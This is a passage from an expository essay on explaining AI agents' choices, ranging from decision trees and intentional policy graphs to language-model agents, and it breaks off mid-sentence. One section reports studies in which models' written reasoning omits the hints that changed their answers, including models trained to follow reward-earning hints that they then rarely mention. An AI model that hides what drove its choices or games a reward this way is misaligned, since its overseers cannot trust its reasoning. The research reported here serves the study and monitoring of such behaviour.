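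This information lets a person judge how much to rely on the robot's choice, but it is less useful for explaining what the robot was trying to achieve or avoid. A model-free agent could disclose all four items without being able to connect the ramp's low value with falls. Cox suggests that a system without a trusted causal model can still show that deviating from its recommendation lowers expected utility, given current information. The learning robot could show only that 6.8 is less than 7. This does not meet Cox's own standard, which requires a causal model for any rational explanation of a decision.

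### Trees that imitate a policy

Another approach fits a simpler model to the agent's behaviour without changing the agent. PolicyExplainer, a program by Mishra and colleagues, fits a decision tree, which reaches an action through a series of yes-or-no questions about features.

1. List the states, with their features and the action that the policy takes in each.
2. Train a tree to predict the action from the features.
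3. To answer "Why this action?", follow the tree from the top to the current state's action, and combine the conditions along the way into a rule.
4. To answer "Why not that action?", find the most similar state in which the policy takes that action, and show the rules for both states.
5. To answer "When do you take this action?", show the rules for the three branches that end in that action and cover the most states.

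Mishra and colleagues tested the program on the taxi problem, a box-moving robot and an agent that recommends drugs for HIV patients. In each case, the tree agreed with the policy at least 99 per cent of the time. They achieved this by deliberately overfitting, or letting the tree memorise its examples. Overfitting normally makes a model unreliable on new cases, but there are no new cases if the examples include every state. But when states are continuous, the program uses only a selection of important ones, so close agreement on those doesn't guarantee agreement elsewhere.

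The box-moving robot could hold two boxes but always carried one at a time, even when it was standing next to the second box. The tree's rule was that the robot picks up a box only when it is holding nothing. A user can predict the robot's actions from this rule, but can't tell what the robot stood to lose by carrying two boxes. The agent's values showed that picking up the second box scored slightly lower, but not why.

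The delivery robot's tree predicts the corridor if the report is "wet" and the ramp otherwise. It matches the policy perfectly, whether the robot calculates, looks up learned values or follows a fixed rule. Researchers call this agreement "fidelity", but a tree with perfect fidelity may not give a faithful explanation. If a caretaker grits the ramp, the calculating robot will take it even when the report is "wet", but the tree will still predict the corridor.

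### Attributing intentions from behaviour

A policy graph is a broader model of an agent from the outside, because it also covers what the agent's actions lead to. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues added goals to such graphs in *Policy Graphs and Intention* (2025), so that the graphs can be used to answer questions about purpose, and gave a fuller account in *Intentional policy graphs* (2026). The method needs only a record of what the agent did.

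1. Describe each recorded situation by a list of simple statements that people understand, such as "the pot is full".
2. Count how often the agent was in each situation s, which actions it took there, and which situation s′ came next. These counts give the probabilities P(s) and P(s′, a | s).
3. Propose "desires" that the agent might have. Each consists of some situations and the actions that would fulfil the desire there.
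4. For each situation s and desire d, compute the intention I_d(s), which is the probability that the agent will go on to fulfil d.
5. Choose a commitment threshold C, and attribute an intention to the agent only where I_d(s) is at least C.

The program calculates intentions backwards from the situations in which the agent can fulfil the desire. In all other situations, the intention is an average over what may happen next:

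I_d(s) = Σ_(a, s′) P(s′, a | s) × I_d(s′)

Suppose the proposed desire is that the delivery robot hands over the parcel early. Before the camera reports, the intention is 0.73 × 0.986 ≈ 0.72. It rises to 0.986 after a "dry" report and drops to 0 after a "wet" one. With a threshold of 0.5, the robot intends to hand it over early until it learns that the floor may be wet.

To explain an action, the program looks for an intention attributed to the agent that the action makes more likely to succeed. If an action lowers the chance of success on average but could raise it in a lucky case, like buying a lottery ticket to get rich, the program presents it as a gamble and gives the odds. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues find that such actions are common in agents trained by reinforcement learning, and suspect that they are left over from exploration.

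Two measures summarise how well the proposed desires fit the agent's behaviour. Interpretability is the share of time when the agent has at least one attributed intention. Reliability is the average probability, at those times, that the agent will fulfil its strongest intention. A lower threshold for attributing intentions makes more of the behaviour interpretable but the attributions less reliable.

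The researchers tested the method on Overcooked-AI, a game in which two agents cook and serve onion soup, and on 830 short recordings of people driving in Boston and Singapore. The desires in the game were to start filling a pot, add more onions and serve soup. The driving desires ranged from staying in lane to ignoring a stop sign. The threshold was 0.5 throughout.

| Agent | Interpretability | Reliability |
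| --- | --- | --- |
| Game agent with access to the pots and serving area | 77% | 91% |
| Human drivers, safe desires | 75% | 92% |
| Human drivers, unsafe desires | 6% | 86% |

The game agent's partner had no intentions by these measures, because it worked in a separate area and couldn't reach a pot or serve soup. Explaining its behaviour required different desires, such as putting an onion on the counter for the other agent. In another kitchen, agents that specialised in serving had an attributed intention only 15 per cent of the time.

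Reliability could be high even if the graph describes the agent badly, because the probabilities come from the graph itself. With a threshold of 0.5, the average can also never be below 50 per cent. In one kitchen, even an agent that acted at random scored highly, though it had an attributed intention less than 0.1 per cent of the time. A better check is to have a program choose its actions by following the graph. For the game agent in the first row, the program earned about 20 points less than the original, whose team averaged 395. This is good evidence that the graph captured most of what mattered to the agent's score.

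The graph can also show where behaviour goes wrong. In one game, an agent stood beside the serving area holding soup for about 100 steps without serving it. The intention to serve attributed to it was very high throughout, so the program flagged the episode. The cause was apparently an onion on the counter beside the agent, a situation it had probably never encountered in training. Finding this is useful to a developer, but the attributed intention failed to predict what the agent did.

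A policy graph has no information about actions the agent never takes, such as using the ramp after a "wet" report. A graph built from the delivery robot's log therefore can't be used to answer "Why not the ramp?" after such a report, which is when someone is likely to ask. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge that answering it would require knowing P(s′ | do(a), s).

### Does the agent want it, or is it just likely?

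In *Explaining Agent Intentions*, Montese (2026) points out that the intention score combines how much an agent favours an outcome with how easy the outcome is to achieve. To separate the two, she proposes "potential intention", the highest score the agent could reach if it chose every action to fulfil the desire. After a "wet" report, the delivery robot's intention to be early is 0 but its potential intention is 0.893, so it could probably be early and is choosing not to try. If the ramp were closed, both numbers would be 0. Calculating potential intention requires the trial runs or a causal model.

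Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, had already made a similar comparison for investigating accidents. They need an MDP of the environment and use it to find the highest and lowest probabilities of an event that any reasonable policy could produce, P_max and P_min. If the agent's own policy produces the event with probability P_π, then

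intention quotient = (P_π − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

scope of agency = P_max − P_min

The quotient and the scope must both be high to count as evidence that the agent acted to bring the event about. When the delivery robot takes the ramp on a dry morning, the quotient for early arrival is 1 and the scope is 0.986, which is strong evidence. The quotient for a fall is also 1, because the ramp is the riskier route, but the scope is only 0.014, far too low to support a conclusion. If the evidence is unclear, Cano Córdoba and colleagues generate similar scenarios, for example with a slower car or a pedestrian who is visible earlier, and average the results.

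Side effects are a problem for both methods. Suppose the corridor route always blocks a fire door, which the robot's utilities ignore. After a "wet" report, the robot blocks the door every time, so a policy graph with the desire "block the fire door" would give it an intention of 1. The quotient and the scope of agency would also be 1. The test from *The Reasons that Agents Act* correctly classifies the blocking as unintended, since a ramp that also blocked the door would still be worth only 6.8. But that test requires the utilities and the causal model, which an outside observer doesn't have.

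Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues accept that attributing intentions to an agent may not be strictly correct, and that some agents may have no explicit intentions. They reply that people routinely explain one another this way, so we should judge the attribution by whether it is useful, reliable and interpretable. This resembles Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we treat a system as having beliefs and desires when doing so predicts its behaviour well, and prediction from goals counts as a sufficient explanation.

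The reply is convincing for many everyday uses. A porter who shares the building with the robot needs to know where it is heading, and "It is trying to deliver early unless the floor looks wet" is a good guide regardless of what is in the robot's memory. The reply is less convincing when someone plans to change the robot or its surroundings, because a policy graph predicts behaviour only in situations like those in the record. Someone who believed that the robot wanted to block the fire door might expect it to change its route if the door moved. An engineer could test this belief by moving the door. If the robot still took the corridor on wet mornings, it had not been going there to block the door.

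## Explaining agents built on language models

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It becomes an agent when engineers connect it to tools, such as a web browser or a robot's controls. The model writes a command, a program runs it and adds the result to the model's text, and the model writes the next command.

Agents built on language models are hard to explain with a decision model because nobody gave them utilities and no file lists the options they compared. They can choose any command they can write, so an engineer can't tell from the program whether the agent considered an alternative. If the network contains anything like a causal model, it is spread over billions of weights, and nobody can read it from them directly.

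Unlike a table of learned values, which also lacks these parts, a language model can answer any why-question in fluent prose, because it learned from text in which people constantly give reasons. Its answer may compare options, predict outcomes and name a foil, as an answer from a decision model would. But the model writes the answer as new text after the choice, and the answer may have little to do with what produced the choice.

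### Asking, reading and testing

Suppose a language model controls the delivery robot. Its instructions include the camera's "wet" report, a map, and a porter's note that robots normally use the corridor. The robot takes the corridor. An investigator can ask the model why it chose that route, read the reasoning it wrote before acting (often called its chain of thought), or change part of the instructions and repeat the run.

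Asked afterwards, the model answers that the floor was wet. Its written reasoning also mentions only the camera report. Because a language model's choices can vary from run to run, the investigator then replays each version of the instructions 100 times, with these invented results:

| Instructions | Runs in which the robot takes the corridor |
| --- | --- |
| "Wet" report, porter's note | 95 |
| "Dry" report, porter's note | 93 |
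| "Wet" report, no note | 40 |

Changing the report makes a difference of 2 runs, which could easily be chance, while removing the note makes a difference of 55. The robot took the corridor mainly because of the note, which neither its answer nor its written reasoning mentioned. The agreement between the answer and the reasoning is weak evidence that either is accurate, since the same network produced both and had the reasoning as input when it produced the answer.

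Written reasoning is still better evidence than a later answer. The model writes it before acting, and every new word depends on the text so far, so the reasoning can influence the choice. But other parts of the text can also influence the choice without appearing in the reasoning.

### Does written reasoning name what changed the answer?

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models' written reasoning acknowledges hints that change their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. When Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched to the hinted answer, its reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of cases on average, compared with 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1.

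In another experiment, the researchers trained models in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hint almost every time, but in most settings they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem without planting hints. They asked models whether X is larger than Y and, separately, whether Y is larger than X. Some models tended to answer "yes" to both, with a plausible argument each time. Such contradictions ranged from 13 per cent of question pairs for GPT-4o mini to 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

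The two sets of rates don't conflict, because Chen and colleagues counted only cases where they already knew that a hint had changed the answer, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues counted contradictions among all their question pairs. A model can also use a hint that gives away the answer without writing anything down, but it would be much harder to hide a long calculation that the model has to write out in order to finish. Written reasoning can therefore still be useful, but an investigator can't rule out a feature just because the reasoning never mentions it. The models tested are old by the standards of late 2026, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

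### Explaining another agent from its rules

Language models can also explain other agents. An engineer can then control what information the model receives, and compare its text with that information.

*Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) starts with a decision tree that imitates the agent, as PolicyExplainer does. A program then gives GPT-4 the tree's rules for the situation in question, a description of the task and some worked examples, and asks for a short explanation.

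They tested this on a simulated rescue mission, in which an engineer clears rubble from rooms and a medic treats victims. Thirty-two people each compared explanations for ten actions. They significantly preferred GPT-4's explanations to template-generated sentences based on the same rules, and did not prefer a human expert's explanations to GPT-4's. In a check of 30 explanations, GPT-4 also made fewer false statements and unfounded assumptions when given the rules than when given five examples of the agent's behaviour or no information about it.

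People can also ask follow-up questions. One person asked why the medic had ignored a victim in one room. GPT-4 replied that the rules did not mention the victim, so either the medic's observation had missed the victim or the medic had not taken the victim into account. This is a good answer because it goes no further than the rules. In a study of five people, participants mostly found such conversations helpful when the agent behaved badly, but not when it did what they expected.

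Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the tree only approximates the agent's real reasoning. A language model can also add reasons that the tree doesn't contain. Given the delivery robot's rule to take the corridor when the ramp is wet, a language model would probably write that the robot wanted to avoid slipping, because that is why a person would avoid a wet ramp. This explanation would be false if the robot was only following a fixed rule.

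### Questioning a simulator

AXIS (Agentic eXplanations via Interrogative Simulation) lets a language model choose and run experiments on the agent it is explaining. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, applied it to simulated self-driving cars. AXIS needs only a simulator in which it can override a vehicle's actions, whereas CEMA needs a probabilistic model.

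In one scene, similar to the lane change that CEMA explained, another car cuts in and slows down to turn right. Someone asks why the self-driving car changed lanes. The program turns the scene into text that lists every vehicle's position, speed and manoeuvres. A round could then go as follows.

1. The language model chooses a query. It can add a vehicle, remove one, ask what a vehicle was doing at a given time, or ask what would happen if a vehicle did something else. Here it asks what would happen if the other car stayed in its lane.
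2. The simulator goes back to the chosen moment and makes the other car stay in its lane. The other vehicles follow their usual policies and react to the change.
3. The program turns the new run into text, including how the self-driving car scored on such things as travel time and smoothness.
4. The language model writes a provisional explanation from everything it has seen so far.

The model writes its final explanation once it replies that it is done or has completed ten rounds. DeepSeek R1's explanation of this scene cited two tests that show what caused the lane change. The self-driving car stayed in its lane when the other car didn't cut in, and removing the other car also made the lane change unnecessary. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, reported a test on the self-driving car itself that shows what the lane change was for. The car had to slow down a lot if it stayed in its lane.

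Gyevnár and colleagues compared AXIS's explanations with those that the same five language models wrote from the original scene alone. The comparison covered ten scenes and 22 questions. Another language model, Claude 3.5, rated from 1 to 5 how much it liked each explanation and how well the explanation matched an expert's account. It also used each explanation to pick the car's goal and next action from four options. Each cell below gives the score without AXIS and then with it.

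| Model | Preference | Correctness | Goal predicted | Action predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.86, 2.50 | 3.00, 3.23 | 59%, 73% | 59%, 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.69, 3.49 | 2.64, 3.18 | 50%, 73% | 59%, 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.81, 2.36 | 3.14, 3.59 | 45%, 64% | 27%, 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.19, 3.15 | 3.59, 4.23 | 55%, 68% | 59%, 55% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3.33, 3.37 | 3.73, 4.00 | 50%, 50% | 59%, 50% |

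The judge's rating of correctness rose for all five models and its predictions of the goal improved for four, but its predictions of the next action got worse for three. With 22 questions, a change of 14 percentage points means a difference of only three questions, so most of these differences are uncertain.

The comparison of ratings is also biased towards AXIS. The researchers used the AXIS explanation from the round that the same judge rated best for preference and correctness combined, but gave the models without AXIS only one attempt each. This selection could account for some of the rise in correctness. The judge's ratings may also differ from people's. It often gave lower ratings to explanations that left out exact times and distances, which people might consider unnecessary.

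I find... <br>
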